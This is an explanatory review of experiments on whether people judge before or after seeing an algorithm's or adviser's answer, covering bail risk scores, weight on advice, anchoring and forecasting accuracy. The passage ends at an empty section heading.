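# Judging Before or After Seeing the Algorithm's Answer: Evidence from Forecasting, Courts, Grading and Content Moderation

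## What does it mean to judge first, and how is its effect measured?

A person and an algorithm often assess the same case. In some American courts, judges deciding on bail have a computer-generated estimate of whether the defendant will return for trial. Essay markers, content moderators and forecasters work with programs that grade, flag or predict. The person usually makes the final decision, but someone has to choose when that person sees the program's answer. It can be shown after the person has committed to a judgment, together with the case, or only once the program has acted. The order may affect how accurate the decisions are, how readily people accept the program's answer, and who is held responsible for a bad result.

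Research on the question grew out of older psychological research on how people take advice. Its standard set-up is the judge–advisor system, in which one party gives advice and the other, called the "judge", makes the final decision. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) points out how closely this resembles a person working with an AI system. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) describe the usual experiment in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. Participants, typically students or lay people, answer numerical questions, see an anonymous adviser's answers and then revise their own, often for a payment that depends on how well they did.

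### One bail case, four arrangements

Suppose police have arrested a 26-year-old man for theft, and a judge must decide whether he waits for his trial at home or in jail. He has missed a court date before, and the decision depends largely on how likely he is to miss another. The court has a risk score, which is an algorithm's estimate of the chance that a defendant will be re-arrested or miss court. This man's score is a 40% chance of missing court. The judge has also learned at the hearing that he has just lost his flat. This is private information, meaning something relevant that she knows and the algorithm was not given.

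In the *human-first order*, the judge reads the file, hears the lawyers and writes down her own estimate, 60%, which is her first judgment. The clerk then shows her the score. She thinks again and settles on 52%.

In the *advice-first order*, the file reaches her with "40%" on the cover sheet, so she sees the number before forming her view. She gives one answer. Papers on AI-assisted decisions usually call this order "concurrent" and the human-first order "sequential".

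*Machine-first review* goes further by letting the program make the initial decision. It applies a cut-off, such as releasing anyone under 50%, and the man goes home unless the judge steps in. If she orders him held, that is an override, a final human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. If she never opens the file, the program's decision stands, so doing nothing has the same effect as agreeing.

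In *parallel judging*, she writes down 60% without seeing the 40%, and a fixed rule combines the two. A simple average gives 50%. For yes/no decisions, the rule needs a way to break ties. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a rule that uses a second person to do this. If the first person and the AI system agree, their answer stands. If they differ, the second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides. Parallel judging and the human-first order both begin with an unaided judgment, but in the human-first order the judge, rather than a fixed rule, decides how much the score should count.

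In practice, decision makers tend to see the algorithm's answer early. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) describe algorithmic advice as a constant part of decision-making today, including in criminal justice. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) also observe that many real decisions include no separate human judgment before the AI is involved.

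### Measuring movement and error

The human-first order leaves two human numbers on record, and the usual way to summarise what happened between them is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

The judge changed her estimate from 60% to 52% after seeing advice of 40%. Her weight on the advice is (52 − 60) / (40 − 60) = 0.4, which means she moved 40% of the way from her first estimate to the advice. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

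The ratio is unreliable when the first judgment is already close to the advice. If she had started at 41% and ended at 44% after seeing advice of 40%, the formula would give −3 for a small change, and if she had started at exactly 40%, the ratio would be undefined. Researchers therefore exclude some cases or limit the range of the ratio. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment in which people revised forecasts after seeing advice, left out cases where the gap was under five units and limited the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. The averages were then 0.38 for advice from a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. These adjustments are reasonable, but they hide anyone who moved away from the advice or overshot it. An average of 0.4 can also come either from everyone moving 40% of the way or from four people in ten copying the advice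 while six ignore it.

In the experiments that Kämmer and colleagues review, people move about a third of the way toward the advice on average. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own opinion more weight than its accuracy relative to the advice justifies. The weight people give the advice cannot establish this on its own, because it doesn't show who was right.

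Studies of probability forecasts often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and answering 50% always scores 0.25. Suppose the man misses his court date. The judge's final 52% scores (0.52 − 1)², or about 0.23. Her first judgment would have scored 0.16, and the algorithm's 40% would have scored 0.36. Some studies report one minus the Brier score, which turns the judge's 0.23 into 0.77 and makes higher scores better, so readers need to know which version a study uses to interpret its results.

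Taking the advice made the judge's forecast worse in this case, but one case is a poor guide to whether she was wise to move, so scores need to be averaged over many cases. If a share *q* of all defendants who look like this one miss court, a forecast *p* has an expected Brier score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term, the squared distance between her forecast and the true rate, depends on what she forecasts. If *q* is 45%, going from 60% to 52% cuts that term from 0.0225 to 0.0049, so she was right to move even though this defendant missed court.

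### Accuracy, deference and accountability

Schoeffer and colleagues complain that research on AI-assisted decisions often confuses how people rely on the AI with how good their decisions are. Arguments about the order of judging tend to add a third issue, responsibility, and all three should be kept separate.

Accuracy is how well a decision matches the facts. Deference means adopting the algorithm's answer, whether or not it is right. Accountability is about who must explain the decision and who bears the consequences if it was wrong. A judge who signs every recommendation without reading it defers completely, is exactly as accurate as the algorithm, and is still officially responsible for the decisions. Berger and colleagues give accountability as one reason for keeping humans involved even where AI predicts as well as they do, since the law can hold a human expert to account but not an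 algorithm. That reason would still apply if the expert added nothing to accuracy.

How often people defer to an AI is only loosely connected to how accurate their decisions are. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, give the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and people who follow it in 66.7% of cases. At that rate of deference, people are 100% accurate if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but 33.3% accurate if they override it only when it is right.

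Real people fall somewhere in between, and ten datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues give an idea of where. The datasets cover yes/no decisions, including skin-cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and re-arrest prediction, so when the person's own answer and the AI's differ, exactly one is right. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person's own answer was wrong, and in about 13 it was the other way round. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the first group and kept their own in 80% of the second.

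That works out at roughly 17 or 18 correct answers in 34 disputed cases. Had people never budged, they would have got the 13. Had they always deferred, they would have got 21, and been wrong in all 13 cases where their own answer had been right. This is how more deference can raise accuracy overall while lowering it on the cases where the algorithm errs. With a person who predicts better than the algorithm the sums reverse, and blind deference costs more than it brings in. (These are averages over very different tasks, so the pattern deserves more trust than the exact totals.)

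In one of the ten datasets, participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People were right 51% of the time unaided, and the algorithm was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues calculate that taking more of the algorithm's advice, without getting better at spotting its mistakes, would have been enough to match or beat their tie-break rule.

People can lose accuracy with an adviser in two ways: by following it too often or too seldom, and by following it on the wrong occasions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure both losses by comparing real participants with two ideal decision-makers. The first follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did but picks the best occasions for it. The gap between the participants and this ideal is the loss from poor discrimination. The second can also choose how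 often to follow the AI, and the gap between the two ideals is the loss from deferring too much or too little. Changing the order of judging might affect either loss. If judging first merely makes people more stubborn, it will help with a bad algorithm and hurt with a good one, but it could help with both if it makes people better at noticing errors. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which effect occurred, so it matters whether a study reports separately on cases where the algorithm was right and cases where it was wrong.

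### What the advice-first order leaves unrecorded

Weight on advice can't be calculated without a first judgment, and nobody records one when the advice comes first. Suppose a judge sees a score of "40%" on the cover sheet and answers 45%. If she would otherwise have said 60%, the score moved her three quarters of the way toward it, but if she would have said 45% anyway, it had no effect. The court's records would be the same in both cases, and the judge herself may not know what she would have said.

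Yes/no decisions raise the same difficulty. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two common measures: the agreement fraction, which is how often the final decision matches the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first decision after seeing the advice. An advice-first study can report only the agreement fraction, which can be badly misleading.

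*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) shows how much agreement with an AI can overstate its influence. In each of 50 cases, participants read a defendant's profile, predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI prediction with a short explanation and predicted again. In the group with a single AI adviser, which was right 70% of the time, final answers matched the AI's in 80% of cases. Most of that agreement existed before participants saw the advice. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the participant switched only 36% of the time. When the first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the participant kept it 73% of the time. To exclude such prior agreement, Guo and colleagues define reliance only over cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, which requires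 knowing the person's own answer.

Researchers therefore tend to use the human-first order. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded a decision before the advice, and only four showed the advice at once (some papers had several experiments and used both). Their selection exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because they kept only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures need a first decision. The human-first order also differs from practice in workplaces where the algorithm's answer is on the screen from the start. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that asking for a first judgment may itself affect the final one by anchoring people to their own guess, pulling them towards it more than the information in it warrants.

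When judges see the algorithm's score first, their unaided answers are never recorded, but comparing randomly assigned groups gives an estimate of the average. Suppose 200 judges read the same file, for which the algorithm's score is 40%. Half are randomly assigned to answer before seeing the score and then revise. They average 60% at first and 52% after revising. The other half see the score first and answer 46% on average. Because the groups were formed at random, 60% is a fair estimate of what the second group would have averaged unaided. The score therefore moved that group about 14 points out of a possible 20, compared with 8 for the first group. The comparison doesn't show how much each judge in the second group moved. All of them may have shifted by 14 points, or seventy may have copied the score while thirty ignored it.

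A fair comparison requires randomly assigning judges to answer before or after seeing the algorithm's answer, because if they could choose, the confident ones might prefer to go first. Both groups need the same cases, since harder cases change both accuracy and deference to the algorithm. They also need the same advice, with the same wording and the same information about the algorithm's track record; otherwise the study is partly a test of presentation. Finally, participants should earn money for the accuracy of their final answer, which gives both groups the same reason to get it right. Paying for the first judgment as well would reward one group for something the other never does. However, participants may take less care over an unpaid first judgment, which makes it easier to abandon.

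Many good experiments meet these conditions but don't test the effect of order. Jakubik and colleagues randomly assigned 121 people to three groups, gave them all the same loan applications and offered a bonus for doing well, but the groups differed in the explanation that came with the AI's recommendation. Guo and colleagues outline a re-arrest study in which 200 participants would each judge 20 defendants alone and then again with AI help. That study could not show what judging first does, because every participant would judge first. One of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reuse comes from an experiment that did vary the order. In it, 531 lay people predicted re-arrest for real offender profiles, and some saw the algorithm's prediction from the start while others saw it only after making their own.

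## Does forming an opinion first make people use advice too little?

Psychologists varied the order of judgment and advice long before the adviser was likely to be a program. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the judge–advisor system and compared people who decided before receiving advice with people who received it first. According to *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017), Sniezek and Buckley felt that existing research revealed little about advice, because studies of groups treated the members as equal partners and studies of individuals left other people out. Their advisers were real participants, who sent the judges written recommendations without discussion. *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006) cites the 1995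 study's finding that decision makers rely more on a highly confident adviser than on a less confident one.

Later researchers often asked for numerical estimates, so that they could measure the weight people put on advice.

### How far people move

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task, then offered them advice without further feedback on their performance. People shifted about 20–30% of the way towards the adviser's estimates. They followed advice more when the adviser had more experience than they did, but even experienced people followed novices' advice to some extent, apparently because people don't like to reject help completely. Some of the shift in these experiments may therefore be politeness. In a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), people could tell good advisers from poor ones but still gave both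 less weight than their own opinions.

A sample question from *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) shows how using advice too little can make estimates less accurate. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, then answered again after seeing their own first answer beside another student's. In the sample question, someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the adviser says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the guesses are 36 years too late and 39 years too early, and their average is off by less than two years. But the students gave advice an average weight of 0.27, which would move this person only to 1885. Of the 30 students, 28 had an average weight below one half, although they earned a bonus for accurate final answers. Students who knew more changed their answers less, and all students tended to give advice less weight the further it was from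 their own answer.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found that people moved an average of 39% of the way from their first estimate to the advice. The average was 32% when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The advice's actual accuracy made no separate difference. The 39% is probably a little high, because studies with smaller effects seem to have gone unpublished and researchers usually count a move away from the advice as no movement.

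Everyone in these experiments judged before seeing the advice. The results therefore show that people who already have an opinion discount advice, but without a comparison group of people who have no opinion, they can't show that the opinion is the cause.

### Hiding the question

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, created such a group by hiding what was being judged. They asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods, such as a bowl of cooked rice, and paid a small bonus for each final answer within 15% of the true value. About half the students saw the name of the food, entered an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and answered again. The rest, the "blindfold" group, saw a letter in place of the name. They had to estimate the calories in "one serving of K" from six estimates by people who knew what K was.

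The students who knew the food started with an average error of 91 calories and used the advice to reduce it to 76. The blindfolded students did better, with an average error of 66 calories, even though they didn't know what they were estimating.

The reason seems to be that the two groups weighted the estimates differently. Students who knew the food kept their first answer 52.5% of the time. Their final answers were on average 27 calories from their own first estimate and about 100 from each of the others. The blindfolded students' answers were about equally far from all six estimates, between 84 and 91 calories. Averaging the six estimates would have beaten both groups, with an error of 55 calories. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel calculated that the average of two randomly chosen estimates has an error of 74 calories, so the students who knew the food did about as well with six estimates as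 they would have by averaging two of them at random. They were also more confident, putting the chance that they were within 15% of the truth at 56%, against 47% for the blindfolded students.

This is the strongest evidence against judging first, but it doesn't isolate the effect of recording a judgment, because one group both knew the food and had written down an estimate. The second experiment, with 89 students, separated these differences by asking nobody for a first estimate. One group saw the food's name together with six estimates, which is the advice-first order, and the other was blindfolded as before. The average errors were again 76 and 66, respectively.

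The students who knew the food did no better when the advice came with the question (76.0) than when they wrote down their own estimate first (76.2). The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different students in separate experiments and the number of outside estimates differed by one. But it gives no sign that writing down a first estimate did any harm. The harm came from having an opinion at all, and people who know the question will usually form one even if nobody asks them to.

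A third experiment put the opinion last. Blindfolded students first made an estimate from five other people's answers, then learned the name of the food and could revise. They changed their answers about 80% of the time, by 56 calories on average across all the questions. Learning the name raised their confidence from 44% to 60%, but their error went from 64 to 66, a difference small enough to be chance. Students who had known the food all along had an error of 78.

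This finding may not carry over to a judge with a risk score, for two reasons. First, the blindfold works by getting people to combine several opinions evenly, and a judge who has one score and no file has nothing to combine. Her blindfolded estimate would simply be the score, so she would be deferring to it. Second, the students had many advisers and knew no more about food than those advisers did. Adding a sixth opinion to an average of five cut the error only from 59 to 55 calories, whereas adding a second opinion to a single one cut it from 91 to 74. A person's own view helps much more when there is only one adviser, and more still if she has information the adviser lacks. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel say that suspending judgment matters less when the decision maker knows more than the advisers.

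### Why people hold on to their own answers

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answers but see only the adviser's number. The student who guessed 1905 for the Suez Canal may remember something about steamships, but gets no reasons for the adviser's answer of 1830. This would explain why knowledgeable people discount advice more, since they can recall more reasons for their own answers.

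However, knowledgeable people also have better grounds for thinking they are right, so the same finding fits the rival explanation that people believe their own judgment is superior. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel object that this belief doesn't by itself explain why people respond to the quality of the advice. The objection seems hasty, because someone can think he is better than most advisers and still notice that some advisers are better than others. The pooled figures from Bailey and colleagues suggest that beliefs about who is better play a part, because people move further towards an adviser who is called an expert, even though the label tells them nothing about the reasons for a particular answer. The two explanations are compatible, and Treffenstädt considers both possible.

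A third possible explanation is that people want to stay consistent with a view they have stated. If that were the main cause, discounting should have largely disappeared in the calorie experiment where nobody stated a first view, but it didn't. The students also worked alone on neutral questions, with money at stake for accuracy, so they had little reason to defend a position. In the third experiment they readily changed answers they had already entered. But Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that the wish to be consistent could be powerful when an opinion is public. That could apply to a judge who announces a view in open court.

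Some earlier researchers suggested that people anchor on their own estimate and adjust it too little. The experiments without a recorded estimate are also evidence against this explanation, but the evidence is weaker here because people could anchor on a number they thought of but didn't write down. Treffenstädt reports that studies comparing the explanations have found more support for access to reasons and for people's belief that they are superior.

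### How much weight advice deserves

Whether a 39% movement is too little depends on how good the advice is. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out the best weight for a simple case. The judge and the adviser each make random errors, independently, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The size of a person's errors is their error variance, the average squared distance between their estimates and the truth. Then:

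best weight on advice = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + adviser's error variance)

If the judge and the adviser are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is one half. If the judge's error variance is three times the adviser's, the best weight is three quarters. It never reaches 0 or 1, because even a poor estimate contains some information. The table shows how much of the judge's own error variance, set at 1, would remain after she used the advice in different ways.

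| Adviser's error variance | Best weight on advice | Left at best weight | Left after averaging | Left after adopting the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/5 | 83% | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Averaging her own estimate with the advice leaves the judge better off than ignoring the advice unless her adviser's error variance is more than three times her own, and better off than copying the advice unless her own is more than three times her adviser's. She can benefit from averaging without knowing who is better. This is why many psychologists treat 50% as the rational weight and anything less as a mistake.

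On the same assumptions, though, the usual discounting seems to add little error. A judge who always moves 39% of the way towards an equally good adviser has an error variance of 0.52, when the best she could do is 0.50. If she instead copies the advice in 39% of cases and ignores it in the rest, with no skill at telling which estimate is better, her error variance is 1.00, the same as without advice. Her average weight on advice is the same in both cases. Many people do treat advice as all-or-nothing. Bednarik and Schultze cite four experiments by Soll and Larrick (2009) in which people picked one of the two estimates in close to half the cases and averaged them in only about a fifth. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore come from people choosing one estimate when they should combine the two.

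Researchers also disagree about whether 50% is the right standard. Soll and Larrick compared averaging with choosing the better estimate, and concluded that averaging is usually more accurate unless the difference in ability is large and easy to see. Choosing also compares better with averaging when judge and adviser share a bias, since an average can't remove an error that both of them make. Bednarik and Schultze reply that people can instead weight the estimates by how good they think each one is. This is more accurate than either rule if people have a rough idea of the difference in ability.

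Overconfidence can lead a judge to give advice too little weight. Suppose her error variance is 1 and she overestimates her accuracy relative to her adviser's by a factor of three. If the adviser is equally accurate, she will give the advice a weight of 25%, close to what Yaniv's students gave it, and her error variance will fall to 0.63, compared with 0.50 if she had averaged the two estimates. If the adviser's error variance is a fifth of hers, the same overconfidence produces a weight of 63% and an error variance of 0.22, which is better than averaging but slightly worse than just adopting the advice. Equal weighting is therefore a reasonable standard when the adviser is about as accurate as the judge, but a poor one when an algorithm is much more or much less accurate than she is.

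Discounting advice that is far from one's own view is also partly sensible. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave 170 students two, four or eight other people's estimates of historical dates. The students tended to ignore the estimates furthest from their own. Dropping outliers can improve accuracy, but only if they are far from the group's consensus, and the students were comparing them with their own estimates instead. A person with a single algorithmic score has no consensus to compare it with. If the score is far from her own estimate, one of the two is probably badly wrong, but the distance alone doesn't show which.

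Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, make a broader objection. They agree that people's best guesses would be more accurate if they gave advice more weight, but they argue that heeding advice also means adjusting how confident one is in those guesses. Advice can make overconfidence worse. For a judge deciding whether a 45% risk estimate is firm enough to act on, how confident to be in the estimate matters as much as the estimate itself.

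### What a first judgment protects

The gain from averaging two people's estimates depends on them making different mistakes. If the judge's estimate has already moved towards the advice, averaging the two improves accuracy less, and agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are right.

Koehler and Beauregard tested whether people can keep their own view separate after seeing someone else's. In their third experiment, 88 students dated 100 historical events with the help of one earlier participant's answers. Half gave their own estimate before seeing the adviser's. The other half saw the adviser's answer first and were asked to enter what they would have guessed without it. The adviser's answer still influenced them. Their estimates were a median of 20 years from it, compared with 55 years for the students who judged first. Asking people afterwards what they would have guessed is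 therefore a poor substitute for recording their judgment beforehand.

The drift also made the adviser seem more accurate. In the first experiment, students estimated the chance that the true date lay within a given range around the adviser's answer. Those who had judged first put it at 48% on average, and those who had seen the answer first put it at 53%, although both groups had the same information by then. The true figure was 18.5%. Koehler and Beauregard call this an illusion of confirmation. In their account, people compare the advice with what they think is their own independent view, which the advice has already shaped, and they trust the advice more because the two match. The effect is small compared with both groups' overconfidence.

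None of this establishes which order gives better final answers. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) tested that directly in five studies and found some evidence against the idea that judging first makes people neglect advice. People who received the advice first ended up close to it less often than people who judged first and then revised. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one of the experiments, in which 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, although participants believed it came from one other survey taker. Those who saw the advice before the photograph started from it and settled a little above or below it. Those who guessed first gained confidence in the advice and followed it if their guess was close to it, but tended to ignore it if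 their guess was far away.

In another of the experiments, with 1,232 people, some of the advice was bad. For example, it might give a 40-year-old man's age as 20 or 60. People who saw the advice first lost accuracy whether it was good or bad, because they moved towards bad advice and away from good advice. Those who judged first were more accurate. Both orders were better than having no advice.

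Together with the calorie experiments, this shows fairly clearly that having their own opinion makes people use advice from other people too little, and that showing them the advice first doesn't solve the problem. They still form an opinion, and they can lose accuracy in other ways.

The two sets of experiments do disagree on one point. Seeing the advice first raised people's confidence in it in Koehler and Beauregard's experiments but lowered it in those of Rader and colleagues. The tasks may explain this. Few students know much about when the Ming dynasty began, so the adviser's date gives them information they lack, whereas anyone looking at a face has an impression of its age and can find fault with someone else's guess. Rader and colleagues also found that people who saw the advice first were more likely to look for further cues, which is evidence against the worry that early advice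 always keeps people from using their own knowledge. A judge reading a thick case file is perhaps more like the person looking at a photograph, though neither set of experiments tested anyone in a judge's position.

Forming an opinion first can also make the advice less useful if the person then talks to the adviser. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who have thought hard about a question are more likely to mention their own view when they ask for help, and so to anchor the adviser. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (2024), they found that people who do this gain less from averaging their estimate with the adviser's, because the two estimates share errors. This could also happen with a chatbot that reads the user's guess in the question, but not with a risk score that has already been calculated.

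### Advice from algorithms

Most of these advisers were people, or at least participants thought they were. People seem to discount advice from algorithms too. Treffenstädt cites a 1995 study by Lim and O'Connor in which people underweighted statistical forecasts that were better than their own, even when they could see the outcomes. But in the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, when the 69 participants received recommendations from two AI systems at once, they gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. An equal split between three opinions would give the same result, so on average they didn't favour their own.

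Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured how far AI advice changed a more familiar kind of decision, how to invest a pension. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance between eleven investment products. Each participant then saw a cautious or an aggressive AI-generated portfolio, assigned at random, and could revise their own. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the two recommendations did. Because of the random assignment, this figure doesn't depend on anyone's first judgment, so researchers could use the same method when people see the advice first. Overall, 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, by about half as much as it suggested. There was no correct portfolio, so we can't tell whether 37% was too little.

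The experiment also tested why people discount advice. Half of the participants saw a short explanation with the recommendation, but it made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the idea that people discount advice because they can't see the adviser's reasons, although one paragraph may be too little to match the reasons people have for their own choice. People who wrongly believed that their first portfolio was better than the AI's revised it as much as others did, but less in the AI's direction. Their belief in their own superiority seems to explain this, although Choi and colleagues asked about it only after the decision, when participants may have been justifying their choice.

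In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a language model or another person tried to talk participants out of their answers. The more confident participants were at the start, the less often either kind of persuader succeeded. A helpful track record made the language model more persuasive but not the human persuaders. Persuaders had an advantage when arguing for the true answer, and this advantage was clearest for humans.

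The larger problem with algorithms may be that people don't adjust enough to how good they are. Choi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Balakrishnan and others in which people combined their own forecast with an algorithm's, giving each nearly the same weight however informative it was. Someone who always moves about 40% of the way toward an algorithm's forecast will rely too little on an excellent algorithm and too much on one much worse than she is. Judging first can't fully explain this, since a fixed habit produces both errors. We can't tell from the pension and forecasting experiments how much judging first contributes, because everyone in them judged first.

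## When people follow a number they saw first, is that a mistake?

The usual argument for judging first is that an early number acts as an anchor. On this view, a judge who sees a 40% risk score before opening the file will start from 40% and stay too close to it. In the classic demonstration, a 1974 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The wheel's number had nothing to do with the question, so any movement towards it was a mistake.

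Other experiments with random numbers have had mixed results. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had judges roll loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number gave five months on average, and those who rolled a high number gave eight. But when Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) rolled dice in front of people who then set prices for goods, the dice had no effect.

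Unlike a random number, a risk score contains information about the defendant, so a rational judge would usually move towards it. The size of the movement doesn't show whether it was a mistake. In the wheel experiment, a 55-point difference between the numbers shifted the answers by 20 points, or 36%. AI recommendations shifted people's pension choices by almost the same amount, 37%, and people give advice an average weight of 39%. A weight of 36% is far too much for a random number, but rather too little for an adviser as accurate as oneself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, treats participants' average weight on advice, 0.51, as a sign of "moderate" anchoring, although that is about the right weight for an equally accurate adviser.

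### Raising and lowering a risk score

In two online experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo tested how risk scores affect lay people. The experiments also appear in Vaccaro's thesis, *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making* (2019). They used COMPAS, a commercial program that courts in several American states use to score defendants' risk.

In the first experiment, 225 people read 40 profiles of real defendants from Florida. They gave each defendant a risk score and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, with a bonus for getting more than 65% right. A third of them saw only the profiles, and their predictions were right 54.2% of the time. Accuracy was 51.0% for the third who also saw the COMPAS scores, and 53.5% for the third who saw the scores with a warning about possible bias against minorities. These differences could be due to chance. COMPAS was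 right 65.0% of the time, so people who saw its scores would have done better by copying them.

Vaccaro and Waldo conclude that the scores didn't significantly affect people's assessments. But accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. The thesis reports one such change, in which people who saw the scores made predictions more favourable to white defendants relative to black ones.

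The second experiment measured the scores' influence more directly. One group saw each COMPAS score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, within the limits of the 0–10 scale. The first group's own risk scores averaged 3.88 and the second group's 5.96, so the first group's average was 35% lower. (The published figure of 42% divides the difference by the midpoint of the two averages.) On average across defendants, the gap between the two groups' own scores was 57% of the gap between the COMPAS scores they saw.

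This shows that people will follow a wrong score, which matters to any court whose program makes errors, but it doesn't establish that they gave the score too much weight. The researchers had told participants that COMPAS used machine learning to predict re-offending, and participants had no reason to suspect that anyone had altered its output. Since the real program predicted better than they did, giving the score more than half the weight could have been reasonable. Vaccaro also found that participants only sometimes noticed the scores' influence, which suggests that they weren't always weighing the scores deliberately.

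### An AI described as 85% accurate

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, looked for anchoring by varying how long people had to think. Their theory is that people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it, but stop too soon because adjusting takes effort. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course, using facts such as absences and past failures. The workers first practised on 15 students and received feedback. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases in which it was, although its accuracy on new students was 66.5%.

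In the test, the workers saw the AI's prediction together with the facts about each of 36 students. For eight students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, which lowered the AI's accuracy to 58.3%. The workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per student and 67% when they had 25 seconds. On the other students, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time.

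A second experiment, with 479 people, included a group who worked without the AI. Across all cases, both the AI and this unaided group were right about 60% of the time. When the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, unaided people were right 61.8% of the time, but most groups who saw the prediction were right only 36–38% of the time. A group who had extra time on these cases and knew that the AI's confidence was low was right 44% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy as evidence of harmful anchoring. Over all cases, however, every group was right 61–62% of the time, because seeing the AI's prediction helped when it was correct.

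Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that people who follow advice they have good reason to trust aren't biased. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and had shown them practice cases that matched that rate. Anyone who uses imperfect advice will do worse on the cases where it is wrong, and could avoid this only by ignoring the advice.

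A worked example shows how much the 85% claim matters. Suppose a participant thinks a student has a 70% chance of failing, and the AI predicts a pass. If the AI is equally accurate for passes and failures, and its errors are independent of hers, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising a probability) gives:

new odds of failing = old odds × (1 − AI's accuracy) / AI's accuracy

Her old odds that the student will fail are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If the AI is 85% accurate, her new odds are 0.41, a 29% chance of failing, so she should switch to "pass". If it is 58.3% accurate, as it was in the test, the chance falls only to about 63%, and she should stick with "fail". A participant who believed the researchers would therefore follow many wrong predictions without any error of reasoning. The reversals also account for most of the gap between the claimed accuracy and the accuracy in the test. Without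 them, the AI would have been right on 29 of the 36 students, or 81%.

Rastogi and colleagues' own definition of anchoring supports Collins. In their model, people combine the evidence in the file, the AI's prediction and their prior belief, and they are anchored if they give the AI's prediction more weight than Bayes' rule would. But in the experiments, the researchers measured only how often people agreed with the AI. To show anchoring, they would have had to work out how often an unbiased person with the same information would have agreed.

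One possible reply is based on the effect of time. The workers had heard the same claim about the AI whether they had 10 seconds or 25, so trust in the claim can't explain why they rejected more wrong predictions when they had longer. But extra time also lets people read the facts more carefully, and someone with stronger evidence of her own should disagree with the AI more often. The first experiment had no unaided group, so it couldn't measure how much the extra time improved people's own judgment. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also weak. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that people adjust from anchors in a single direction.

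### Following advice known to be useless

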